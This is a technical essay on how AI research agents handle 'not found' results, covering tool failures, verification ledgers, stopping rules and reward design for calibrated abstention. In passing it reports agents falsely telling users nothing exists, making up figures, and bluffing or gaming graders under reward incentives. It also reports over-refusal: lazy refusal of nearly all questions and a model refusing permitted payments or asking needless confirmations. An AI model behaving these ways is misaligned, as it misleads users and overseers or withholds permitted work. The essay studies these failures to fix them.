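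Some agents hedge everything. In *PhantomBench*, the models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A research agent might add "this list may be incomplete" to every report, including those where the clerk put all the relevant cases at the front. The tester can detect this by comparing the agent's caveats and probabilities across the versions. If they stay the same when the correct answer changes from 0% to 50%, the reader learns nothing about the sample from them.

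### When the tester is wrong about absence

A tester who works with the open web faces the same problem as the agent, because something the tester believes does not exist may exist. *PhantomBench* recombined parts of real names to make new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those not found in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. A web search still flagged 4.6% of these supposedly nonexistent concepts. A separate check found that 6.9% had a variant in the corpus, such as one with a different word ending, though not all the variants meant the same thing.

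The tester could have anticipated an error of about this size before testing any model. Of 109,573 candidate names, 31,001 appeared in the corpus, including 3,402 that appeared once and 1,895 that appeared twice. Chao1, the formula used earlier for lost medieval books, estimates that the corpus missed at least 3,402²/(2 × 1,895) ≈ 3,050 real names, or 3.9% of the 78,572 names not found. The close match with 4.6% may be partly luck, since web pages copy each other and the web check can be wrong in both directions, but the estimate would still have been a useful warning.

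The mistake hardly affects *PhantomBench*'s conclusions, but it would matter more when testing a very good agent. If 4.6% of the "nonexistent" things are real, an agent that recognises all of those will lose 4.6 points for correct answers, while an agent that says none of the things exist will get full marks.

*From Intent to Evidence*, the March 2026 proposal to test whether agents can prove non-existence, is also weak because its non-existence tasks can't distinguish a good search from a habit of disbelief. They have no matching questions about real reports that sound just as unlikely. Grok Deep Research tied for the best score on these tasks, 46.9%, with a version of Qwen3 classed as a reasoning model, not a search system. Evidently a model could match the best research agent by doubting that an unlikely-sounding report, such as one on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation, exists.

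Another of its tasks has a sounder basis, because an agent that reads a report in full can properly conclude that a figure is missing from it. The agent has to extract the same figure from five fund companies' investment reports, some of which omit it. None of the 16 systems passed any item of this kind.

The task about the invented bank report would be fairer with a closed collection. The tester could also invent the bank and give the agent a list of its reports that omits the one it is asked about. In one version, the list covers every report the bank has written, and the correct answer is that the report does not exist. In the other, it covers only the reports the bank has published, and the correct answer is "unknown", because the bank may have sent the report only to clients.

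## Changing the agent's tools, search routine and reports

A developer whose agent mistakes partial sources for complete ones can do a lot before retraining the model. Adding a warning to the prompt may reduce one error while increasing the other, as extra instructions often did in CROWN-QA. Some changes to the search tool take a single line and give the agent information that no prompt can supply. Changing the search routine takes more computation because it adds model calls or reading. A reporting template is easy to write, but the agent can fill it in only if its tools and routine have collected the details.

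### What an empty result can mean

In a discussion of web standards quoted by Reschke (2020), Poul-Henning Kamp said any librarian knows that "Found" is much simpler than "Not found". A research agent can find nothing for at least five different reasons.

| What happened | In the hospital example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No match | No document in the collection mentions diverted calls | A complete search with filters that are known to work |
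| No permission | The policies are on an intranet that the agent's account cannot open | A notice that the tool hid some items |
| Stale index | A hospital posted its policy yesterday, and the index is a week old | The date of the last update |
| Malformed filter | The agent entered "England" where the tool expects "ENG" | An error message, or a copy of the query as the tool ran it |
| Truncated output | The tool cut a 200-page manual to 20 pages, and the agent searched those | The full length, or the total number of matches |

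Only the first is evidence about hospitals, but the web's rules allow the second to look the same. The standard definition of "404 Not Found", in *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), includes cases where a server won't disclose that a page exists, as ip.now.to's *HTTP 404 Status Code Explained* notes.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent queries with deliberately malformed filters to commercial data services from 27 vendors. One service finds people by seniority and company size. A search for "vp" returned 28,417 people, but the same search for "vice_president" returned none and gave no error message. When the company size was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. The first mistake could lead an agent to report a false absence, and the second could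 lead it to report a count nearly six times too high.

All 111 faulty queries produced an error when a service declared its accepted values in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when a service described them only in prose. Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that ran into these silent failures. The models noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user there was nothing to find, and in 12% they made up a figure.

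Adding the accepted values to the tool's machine-readable description fixed the problem. The models used a wrong value in all 88 attempts before the change and in none of 89 afterwards. Li and several colleagues work for Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services. A free-text search has no list of accepted values to declare, but for a tool with fixed categories, such as country or document type, this is probably the easiest improvement available.

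Truncation is harder to fix because it can happen in several places. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then calls "the records". They confirmed 91 silent failures of various kinds in 15 scientific databases and similar resources, 77 of them in the resource's programming interface or the code connecting it to the agent. They tested for problems that the documentation already hinted at, so the count does not show how common such failures are. They also noticed that the agent generally told the user about an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often did not say that a list might be incomplete.

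Many systems now save long results to a file instead of cutting them, and the agent chooses which parts to open. This preserves the evidence but doesn't ensure that the agent uses it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared the two approaches with a chemistry simulator whose reports can run to more than 800,000 characters. Agents that got a table of contents computed the correct value about as often as agents that got the report itself, but they gave that value as their answer less often.

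A developer's essay, *"Not found" is not "does not exist"*, describes an agent that ran into both problems. Someone had asked it to search a chat workspace to check whether an event had happened. One query had a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the tool accepted the query and returned nothing. Another query's output overflowed into a file that the agent never opened. The agent reported that the event had never happened, although it had.

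The agent had run a control query to check that the tool worked, but without the faulty filter. A useful control searches for something known to be in the collection, using the same filters as the real query. Before reporting that no English hospital diverts its calls, for example, the agent could use the same country filter to search for an English hospital known to use vests. The empty result is worthless if the control fails, and even if it succeeds, which shows that the filter works, the detection probability could still be low. To estimate that probability, the agent needs a set of known items, like the 102 articles in the Spanish plume test.

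### Two empty replies compared

Suppose the agent searches a register of hospital policies for a region with 40 hospitals. The table shows a typical empty reply beside a more informative one.

| | Bare reply | Informative reply |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool returns | "Results: none" | "Results: none. Searched the full text of all 1,840 policies from 38 of 40 hospitals, dated January 2015 to November 2026. Index updated 1 December 2026. Query as run: 'divert' and 'calls' in the same document. Filters: none. Items hidden from this account: none." |
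| What the agent can conclude | This query returned nothing | None of the 1,840 policies contains both words |
| What remains possible | Any of the five events in the earlier table | Two hospitals are missing, a policy may use other words, and a ward may divert its calls without a written policy |

Even the better reply does not justify the claim that "no hospital in the region diverts its calls". But it gives the agent three useful next steps: contacting the two missing hospitals, trying other wording such as "silence the ward phone", and asking someone who works on a ward. After the bare reply, the agent can only guess what to try next.

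The tianpan.co blog post *No Results Is Not Absence* recommends most of these fields and suggests that a tool also report whether it searched everything or stopped after the top results. It proposes that software check these details before the agent can tell a user that something does not exist. If the search did not cover the question, the software would replace the empty result with a marker of uncertainty. The post reports no test of this and acknowledges that whether an agent uses the extra fields correctly is a separate problem.

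A developer could put the coverage details in a separate tool that the agent calls when it needs them. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with ten models and 300 pairs of office tasks. In one pair, the user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The approver's limit is $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other, but the tool that returns the payment policy omits it. The agent can get every missing fact by calling a second tool.

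In the versions where the action was forbidden, use of the second tool ranged from 1.7% of cases for GLM-4.7-Flash to 91.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 48%. To get full marks on a pair, a model had to recover the facts in both versions, refuse the forbidden action and carry out the permitted one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 58.4%, and GLM-4.7-Flash scored zero. GPT-6-Luna recovered the facts in 83% of the forbidden cases but scored 30.5% on the pairs, partly because it often refused permitted actions too.

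Access to the second tool reduced forbidden actions for all ten models, by 0.7 to 45.3 percentage points. These tasks test permission to act, not claims of absence, and the GPT and Claude models were the fast versions. Still, an agent that doesn't ask for a missing payment limit may not ask what an index covers either, so including the coverage details in every search reply is safer.

### A running ledger of what is verified

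Better replies help with a single search, but a long investigation also needs a way to track which points are still open. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent believes it has finished although some of the user's conditions remain unverified or the evidence contradicts them. They took 215 questions, each with at least three independent conditions, from five benchmarks. A comparable task would be to find a hospital that uses vests, diverts its calls and has more than 500 beds.

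A separate model read each agent's working and recorded, for every condition on every candidate answer, whether the evidence supported the condition, refuted it or left it unknown. It also recorded whether the agent believed the condition held. It classed an answer as under-verified if the evidence did not support every condition, even when the answer was correct. People who checked a sample of these classifications agreed with 93% of them.

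Ko and colleagues tested eight search agents, two of them with two sizes of model. Under-verified answers made up 52% of the total for the best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and 95% for the worst. Even among all of Tongyi's answers, 19% were correct but under-verified, so a test that scored only correctness would have missed them. The ledger showed four patterns of failure:

- **Bare assertion.** The agent states that a condition holds without having found any evidence for it.
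- **Overlooked refutation.** The agent retrieves evidence against a condition and does not act on it.
- **Stagnation.** The agent repeats similar searches, learns nothing new about an open condition and then answers anyway.
- **Premature exit.** The agent stops without ever having addressed a condition.

Ko and colleagues then updated the evidence part of the ledger after every step and showed it to the agent. Under-verified answers fell by up to 26.5 percentage points and accuracy rose by up to 11.6 percentage points (the abstract writes both as "%"). Both results come from the same agent, a simple search-and-reason loop called ReAct running on gpt-oss-120b. The table compares the ledger with a version that only forced this agent to keep searching.

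| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | Correct | Under-verified | Correct and fully verified | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.1% | 76.3% | 17% | 43.8 |
| Forced to search longer | 41.3% | 52.9% | 32% | 70.5 |
| With the ledger | 50.7% | 49.8% | 32% | 41.6 |

Searching longer produced most of the same drop in under-verified answers. Both versions got 32% of questions right with full verification, so the ledger's additional correct answers all had at least one condition still unsupported. The ledger was therefore about as good as longer searching at keeping claims within the evidence. It was also more accurate and took many fewer steps, although each update needs an extra model call.

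Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest agent, gained only 2.2 points in accuracy, and its share of under-verified answers fell by only 0.7 points. However, its average number of steps fell from 48.1 to 16.9. A smaller model maintained its ledger, which may have limited the gain.

The study did not test absence claims, but a similar ledger should work for them because it separates "unknown" from "refuted". For the group of 12 hospitals, an agent could keep one row per hospital and mark it "diverts calls", "does not" or "unknown". It could write "none of the 12" only if every row was marked "does not", and a simple program could check this.

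Some systems already enforce such a rule in code. In *VeriTrace* (2026), the software rejects an agent's request to finish while any item in its research plan lacks a finding. The agent must then search again, or remove the item if the evidence shows it is irrelevant. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a system in which sufficient evidence for each research step is defined before the agent starts looking. For absence claims, the rule should also accept "searched, still unknown" as a final entry. Otherwise an agent that can't reach two of the managers will have to keep searching, drop their hospitals or guess.

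### Deciding when to stop

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, list the facts that a question requires and let the agent stop only when the retrieved text supports all of them. Without this rule, an agent running on a small model stopped before the text supported all the facts on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the benchmark. When they made it continue on 511 such questions from one benchmark, exact-match accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

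This works for facts that a document can state, but few documents state that something doesn't exist, so an agent checking an absence claim needs another reason to stop. Agents and people often stop when nothing new turns up. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, followed seven research agents step by step and found that they increasingly retrieved documents they had already seen. After several steps, the agents stopped finding new relevant documents because they had run out of new queries, even though relevant documents often remained.

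Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study on a medical or scientific question, use a more careful method. They start with a fixed set of records from database searches, and software ranks the unread ones by likely relevance. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives reviewers a rule for stopping before they have read every record.

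1. Choose a target recall for the fixed set, and a confidence level, such as 95% for each.
2. Read records in ranked order until few relevant ones turn up. Let *a* be the number of relevant records found so far.
3. Abandon the ranking and draw unread records at random. Let *b* be the number of relevant records found in these draws.
4. Calculate how many relevant records the unread pile must have held at the start of the draws for recall to be below the target *t*. The smallest such number is (*a* + *b*)/*t* − *a*, rounded down, plus one.
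5. Calculate the chance of drawing *b* or fewer relevant records if the pile held that many. Stop if the chance is below 5%, and otherwise keep drawing.

One of their test sets had 5,999 records, of which 47 were relevant. After the software had found 45 of these, 5,029 records remained unread. With *a* = 45, *b* = 0 and *t* = 0.95, step 4 gives 45/0.95 − 45 ≈ 2.4, which rounds down to 2, and adding one gives 3. If three relevant records remained, recall would be 45/48, or just under 94%, so the reviewers have to rule out three or more relevant records among those unread.

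If three relevant records did remain, the chance that *n* random draws would miss them all is about (1 − *n*/5,029)³. This falls below 5% at *n* = 3,176, so the reviewers would have to read 63% of the remaining pile without finding anything relevant. Another test set required ruling out 13 or more relevant records among 3,369, which takes only about 690 draws with no relevant record. Reviewers must read much more of the pile to show that almost nothing remains when there were few relevant records to begin with.

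To write "there are no others", an agent has to rule out even a single one. In the first pile, that takes 4,778 blank draws out of 5,029, or 95% of the pile. A 95% recall target therefore doesn't justify a claim of "first" or "only".

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 methods for deciding when to stop screening, using records from 81 reviews. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule never stopped before reaching its target, though one of its inventors co-wrote the paper. But with a 95% target, the rule continued through an average of 34% of the records left after the target had been reached.

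Searches that stopped after a fixed run of irrelevant records found only 34% of the relevant records on average. Agents do something close to this when they stop because "nothing new turns up". Repke and colleagues often saw long stretches with no relevant records before the software found a new cluster of them, and most of the methods stopped too early, during one of these stretches.

### Stopping when the decision is clear

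Sometimes a user doesn't need every study. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) consider someone who only wants to know whether a medical test is accurate enough. One of their thresholds is a sensitivity of 75%, where sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. After each relevant study, software combines the results so far and calculates a 95% confidence interval. The search stops once the whole interval is above or below the threshold. An estimate of 86% with a margin of eight points would stop the search, because the interval's lower end is 78%.

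Across 135 test outcomes, the decision on sensitivity matched the one from the full evidence 92.6% of the time, although the search had found only 42% of the relevant studies. For false positives, the decision matched 97.0% of the time, with 31% of the studies found.

An agent could use the same idea to decide whether more than 10% of hospitals use vests, but only with a representative sample. In the earlier example, 20% of hospitals used vests, but the interval from the agent's documents had an upper limit of about 4%, so the agent would have stopped searching and confidently concluded that fewer than 10% did. Fletcher and Stevenson compared early decisions with decisions based on the full collection, so their test could not detect a bias that affects the whole collection. The method also can't support claims of "first" or "none", because these depend on the studies the agent hasn't read.

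### Why these rules do not carry over to the open web

The rule from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen requires knowing how many records are unread and drawing from them at random. Nobody can count the unread web pages relevant to a question, and a search engine returns the pages it ranks highest, not a random sample. Each new query also adds pages that were not in the original set. Comparing two searches by capture-recapture gives only a rough estimate of the total, usually one that is too low.

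Searching a fixed collection made a large difference in Roh and Han's results. On questions from one benchmark, their agent met the stopping condition 67.6% of the time when it searched a small pool known to contain the answer, but 6.4% of the time when it searched all of Wikipedia. The condition was still informative in the Wikipedia searches, because 39% of the answers were right when the agent met it, compared with 11% overall.

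An agent can still use the statistical rule by turning part of the web into a fixed collection. For example, it could download all 1,840 policies from the register, rank them, read the most promising and then sample the rest at random. The resulting claim would cover only those policies. For the rest of the web, the agent should try routes that could reach what its earlier searches missed, stop when its budget runs out, and report that it stopped for that reason.

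### A template for absence and frequency claims

Human reviewers often leave this information out. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 published reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read. In 57 of them, the reviewers did not say how they decided when to stop, and only seven addressed the possible bias. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) asks reviewers who stop early to explain why and to assess the risk that they missed papers.

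An agent can record most of the necessary details automatically during its run.

| Field | What to include |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact group, place and period that it covers |
| Sources | The collections searched, with their size and coverage if known |
| Queries | The wording and filters, and how many results the agent saw, opened and read |
| Dates | When the agent searched, and when the index was last updated |
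| What it could not see | Failed pages, paywalls, other languages, and cases that nobody wrote about |
| Confidence | A probability, a range or "can't estimate", with the reason |

The full record can go in a note at the end, so that the text needs only the details that would change how a reader takes the claim. In the hospital example, the agent's first bad sentence was "No hospital diverts its calls during the medicine round." With the template, it becomes:

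> I found no hospital that diverts its calls during the medicine round, but at least one of the world's thousands of hospitals probably does. I searched the web in English on 2 December 2026 and read parts of 40 documents, most of which came from two queries. I could not see routines that hospitals have not published.

The second was "Vests are rare." A better version is:

> One hospital in these documents uses "do not disturb" vests. I can't estimate how common they are, because most of the documents don't describe what nurses wear, and hospitals with vests may be more or less likely than others to write about them.

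The second passage relies on the search details in the first, so the agent doesn't have to repeat them.

### Whether the caveats bury the findings

Readers would tire of a report with 30 such passages and might start skipping them, including the ones that matter. Excessive caution can also make an agent useless. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6-Luna had permission to pay an invoice and found the missing fact that it was unpaid, but then stopped to ask for confirmation that the invoice belonged to the supplier.

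But an agent needs these statements only for claims that its conclusion depends on. It can check by asking whether its advice would change if the claim were false. If a user plans to spend months designing a call-diversion scheme because no hospital has one, the agent should include all of the statements. They aren't needed if the user only wants a list of ideas, since it then makes no difference whether vests are rare. The caveat can also apply to only part of an answer. When a necessary tool fails, *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, accepts an answer that clearly labels the parts the agent could not verify.

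This reply is weak because the agent may not know what the user will do with the report. A passing remark that some hospital was "the first" to use vests could end up in a press release. The agent should therefore delete unsupported claims about absence or frequency that its conclusion doesn't need. For example, it can shorten "Eastfield was the first hospital to use vests" to "Eastfield uses vests", which needs no caveat.

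## Training the model to match its claims to its sample

An agent can have a full record in its context of what it did and didn't search and still write "none", because its training may have rewarded that answer. Developers usually finish training a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

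Suppose the grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "unknown". An agent has found no hospital that diverts its calls and is 70% sure that none exists. It earns 0.7 points on average by answering "none" and nothing by answering "unknown", so to maximize its score it should answer "none", as it should if it were only 51% sure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes. A search tool doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails to settle the question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

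### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "unknown" still earns zero. If the agent's answer has a chance *c* of being right, its average score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9. An agent that asserts "none" at 70% confidence then scores 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 on average, so it does better to answer "unknown". At 95% confidence it scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 and should assert. (At *t* = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

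The cut-offs suggested earlier for wording absence claims can be converted into penalties. "Probably none" allows a 20% chance of being wrong, so *t* is 0.8 and the penalty is 4. "There is none" allows 1%, so *t* is 0.99 and the penalty is 99.

Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for tests, but training a model to follow it proved harder. One team put a random threshold in each training prompt, applied the matching penalty, and found that the model behaved much the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

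Suppose two answers in a group of eight are "unknown" and the other six are wrong. Each wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at a threshold of 90%. After the division, the algorithm receives the same numbers at both thresholds, +1.73 for each "unknown" and −0.58 for each wrong answer, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The size matters only in groups that contain correct, wrong and "unknown" answers, and such groups were rare.

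He and colleagues drop the division and shrink all rewards at high thresholds, so that a few huge penalties don't dominate training. With a small model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% raised abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. On a test of obscure facts, even a larger model missed the stated threshold by an average of 37 percentage points. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and factual knowledge, and the study did not test claims of absence or frequency. Its highest threshold was 90% in training and 95% in testing, below the 99% needed for "there is none".

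A large penalty can also make a model stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model that got about 70% of grade-school maths problems right when it answered. It kept answering under a penalty of roughly 3, but under a penalty of roughly 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of problems in both runs, although it could presumably have solved the easiest ones with more than 90% confidence. A model in this state has trouble recovering because, when all eight responses in a group are "unknown", they earn the same score and the algorithm has nothing to compare. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a mathematical analysis of this collapse, concludes that this safeguard is weaker here than a common simplified version of it suggests.

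### Examples in matched pairs

A threshold sets how sure the model needs to be, but the model also has to learn what should make it sure. For that, it needs examples in which the same documents call for different answers because they reached the agent in different ways. The test item about the clerk's 20 hospital reports provides such a pair. The right answer is "none" if the clerk sorted the pile so that any report of diverted calls would come first, and "unknown" if the clerk shuffled the pile.

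Min and colleagues built their test from pairs like this, and Belardinelli and colleagues built theirs from sets of three. A trainer could generate new examples with either method, as long as the original test items stay out of the training data.

If every training example is a failed web search and the right answer is always "unknown", the model can earn full marks by always giving that answer, without reading anything. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this when they trained a model to judge whether short computer programs were correct. Before training, the model recognised 80% of the correct programs. After 30 steps of training on faulty programs alone, it called every correct program faulty. This was a single run, but the reason is plain, since "faulty" had been the right answer every time.

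Mixing some unanswerable questions into training is a common compromise, and its effects are hard to predict. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this with a search agent, making 30% of the training questions unanswerable. When the agent started with no practice in searching, it refused 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. When it had first learned from 5,000 examples of good searches, it refused only 1.8% of questions. The unanswerable questions were not closely matched to the answerable ones, so an agent might have learned which kinds of question to refuse instead of what evidence to require.

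The trainer should also label each example according to the selection rule, whatever the unseen reports contain. R-Tuning, an older method that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses for comparison, trains the model to add "I am sure" to answers it got right before training and "I am unsure" to the rest. For absence claims, this would reward luck. An agent that says "none" after one poor search will be right in every region where no hospital diverts its calls, and it would learn to be sure in those cases.

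A trainer can go further and reward the model only when it gets every version of an item right, which is how Belardinelli and colleagues score their test. A model that always refuses then earns nothing. But a model early in training will rarely get every version right either, so the trainer may need to start by rewarding single correct answers.

### When the grader can't check "none"

A grader cannot verify an answer of "none" by opening a document. If the trainer wrote "none" in the answer key wherever their own search found nothing, the agent will earn points for missing the same things the trainer missed.

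The experiments on computer programs come closest to this situation. "This program is correct" is an absence claim, because it means that no input makes the program fail. No number of passed tests can prove it, though a single failing input disproves it. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model a fixed reward for answering "correct", whether or not that was true, and a larger reward for answering "faulty" and giving an input on which the program actually failed. On a faulty program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns the fixed reward, while answering "faulty" earns a reward only if the model finds a failing input.

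Their basic prediction is that the model learns to bluff when bluffing earns more reward on average. If an agent finds an existing hospital in 40% of its attempts, a verified find must earn more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the reward of an unchecked "none" for honest searching to earn more on average. They tested the prediction in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and the maths problems described above. No model ended up bluffing (or, in maths, refusing to answer) if honest attempts had earned more on average at the start of training. Some models stayed honest even when honest attempts had earned slightly less at the start, because they got better at finding examples during training.

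Raising the reward for finds even further caused the opposite error. When the average reward for an honest attempt was three times that for a bluff, two models ended up labeling about half of the correct programs as faulty. A research agent trained with similar rewards might start presenting vague documents as examples of diverted calls.

After the models had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to their internal activity before training could still separate the two kinds of case well. The models were small and the researchers had planted the errors, so the exact ratios won't carry over to research agents. But the result suggests that a model may write "none" because training rewarded that answer, even though the model contains the information needed to answer better.

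Invented collections avoid the problem of grading "none", so they are useful for training as well as testing.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Instead of setting a threshold, the grader can ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability earns the most on average. The Brier score is one such rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use it in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its confidence:

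- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if the answer is wrong

If the answer has a chance *c* of being right, the average reward works out as

*c*² − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is zero when *q* equals *c*, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The first term grows with *c*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an agent answers "none" and that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the agent earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% confidence, 0.45 by stating 50% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

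The score must include a point for a right answer. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under some scoring rules, a model can still score better this way even with the point. For example, under the logarithmic rule, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the absurd answer would score zero.

The RLCR reward can be derived from the threshold penalty. If the threshold scores are multiplied by 1 − *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one scores −*t*. A model with confidence *q* answers at every threshold below *q*, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives the RLCR reward exactly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward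 the same way. A trainer who doesn't know which threshold users will want can therefore train the model to state probabilities and let each user apply a cut-off afterwards.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

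| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained on right and wrong answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tests it halved the error, while ordinary training increased it. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

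The missing paragraphs make this study more relevant to research agents than most calibration studies, since the model had to recognise that its documents lacked something. But the model never had to work out how the paragraphs were chosen, and the study did not test claims of absence or frequency.

### Search agents that learn to say "unknown"

An agent that controls its own search can make a question easier by searching further, or avoid the work by giving up. Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave their agent one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and a fixed reward for saying that it lacked information. When the agent had no practice in searching, a fixed reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions, which they call lazy refusal. Its attempts to answer seldom succeeded at first, and refusing required no search.

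They solve this by setting the reward for refusing separately for each question. They first measure how often an agent trained without abstention gets each question right, then give a smaller reward for refusing the ones it usually gets right. A "courage" setting lowers the reward for refusing further, and another adjustment corrects the agent if it refuses too often or too rarely overall. At the best setting, for an agent that had already practised searching, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. It refused 19% of questions, and its accuracy over all questions fell slightly, from 55.2% to 52.9%.

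That is a good result for factual questions, but the method would fail on absence claims. An agent that says "none" after every failed search will have a perfect record on questions where the answer is "none". The method would treat this as competence and give almost no reward for "unknown", even if the searches were worthless. The agent would also answer too readily for a research report. At the best setting, ignoring the overall adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing once the chance of being right exceeds about 25%.

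*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a system that trains one model both to search and to answer. When the answering part abstains, the system could start another round of searching instead of passing "unknown" to the user. The abstentions seem to have been informative, because accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers forced the answering part to answer in the same cases. For an absence claim, another round helps only if it can reach documents that the earlier rounds couldn't.

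An RLCR-style reward also encourages searching if the trainer scores the agent against the truth. Suppose the agent knows that one hospital diverts its calls in half of all regions, and none do in the other half. If it reads nothing and says "none" with 50% confidence, it earns 0.25 on average. If it reads a random 20 of the region's 40 reports, it has a 25% chance of finding the diverting hospital and earning a full point. Otherwise its best answer is "none" with 67% confidence, which earns 0.44 on average. Overall, reading the reports raises its average reward to 0.58.

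These studies measured whether agents answered factual questions correctly and when they declined to answer. They did not measure how agents report a failed search for something that may not exist, or whether agents call things rare.

### Hedging for the grader

When a grader judges confidence from wording, a model can learn to sound confident or hedged without learning when it should. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training reward that ranked a confident correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the grader's reliance on phrasing, and the developers switched to a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward discourages only guesses made with less than 50% confidence, because above that level answering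 should earn more on average than abstaining.

For a research agent, the equivalent would be a sentence such as "vests may be relatively rare". A grader could accept it as hedged, but the reader would still come away thinking that vests are rare. A number is harder to fudge, but RLCR scores only the stated number, so an agent could put 67% in the confidence field and still write "no hospital diverts its calls" in the report. The trainer therefore also has to grade the report's claims, using rules written in advance. Matched pairs expose blanket hedging in training, as they do in a test.

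### Calibration that stays with the training questions

RLCR halved calibration error on other tests, which makes it one of the better cases of transfer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also reports training a model with a Brier reward, on general-knowledge questions. The model's calibration error fell from 42% to 16% on those questions but barely changed on unfamiliar maths problems, going from 32% to 33%. The model did get better at ranking its maths answers, so its confidence was still informative even though the numbers were wrong.

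Other results from 2026 are mixed. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained models to answer from retrieved documents and found that how well abstention transferred depended on which question sets the model was trained and tested on. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports inconclusive results from reinforcement learning and also tested a separate filter that decides which answers to show. On one set of questions, a filter calibrated on a different set ranked the answers better than before but did more harm than good overall.

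An agent can also become well calibrated by learning how often it succeeds overall. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state their chance of success as they worked on simulated tasks. Their average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while the actual success rate was about 6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning that success was rare, although the agents also got better at telling promising attempts from hopeless ones.

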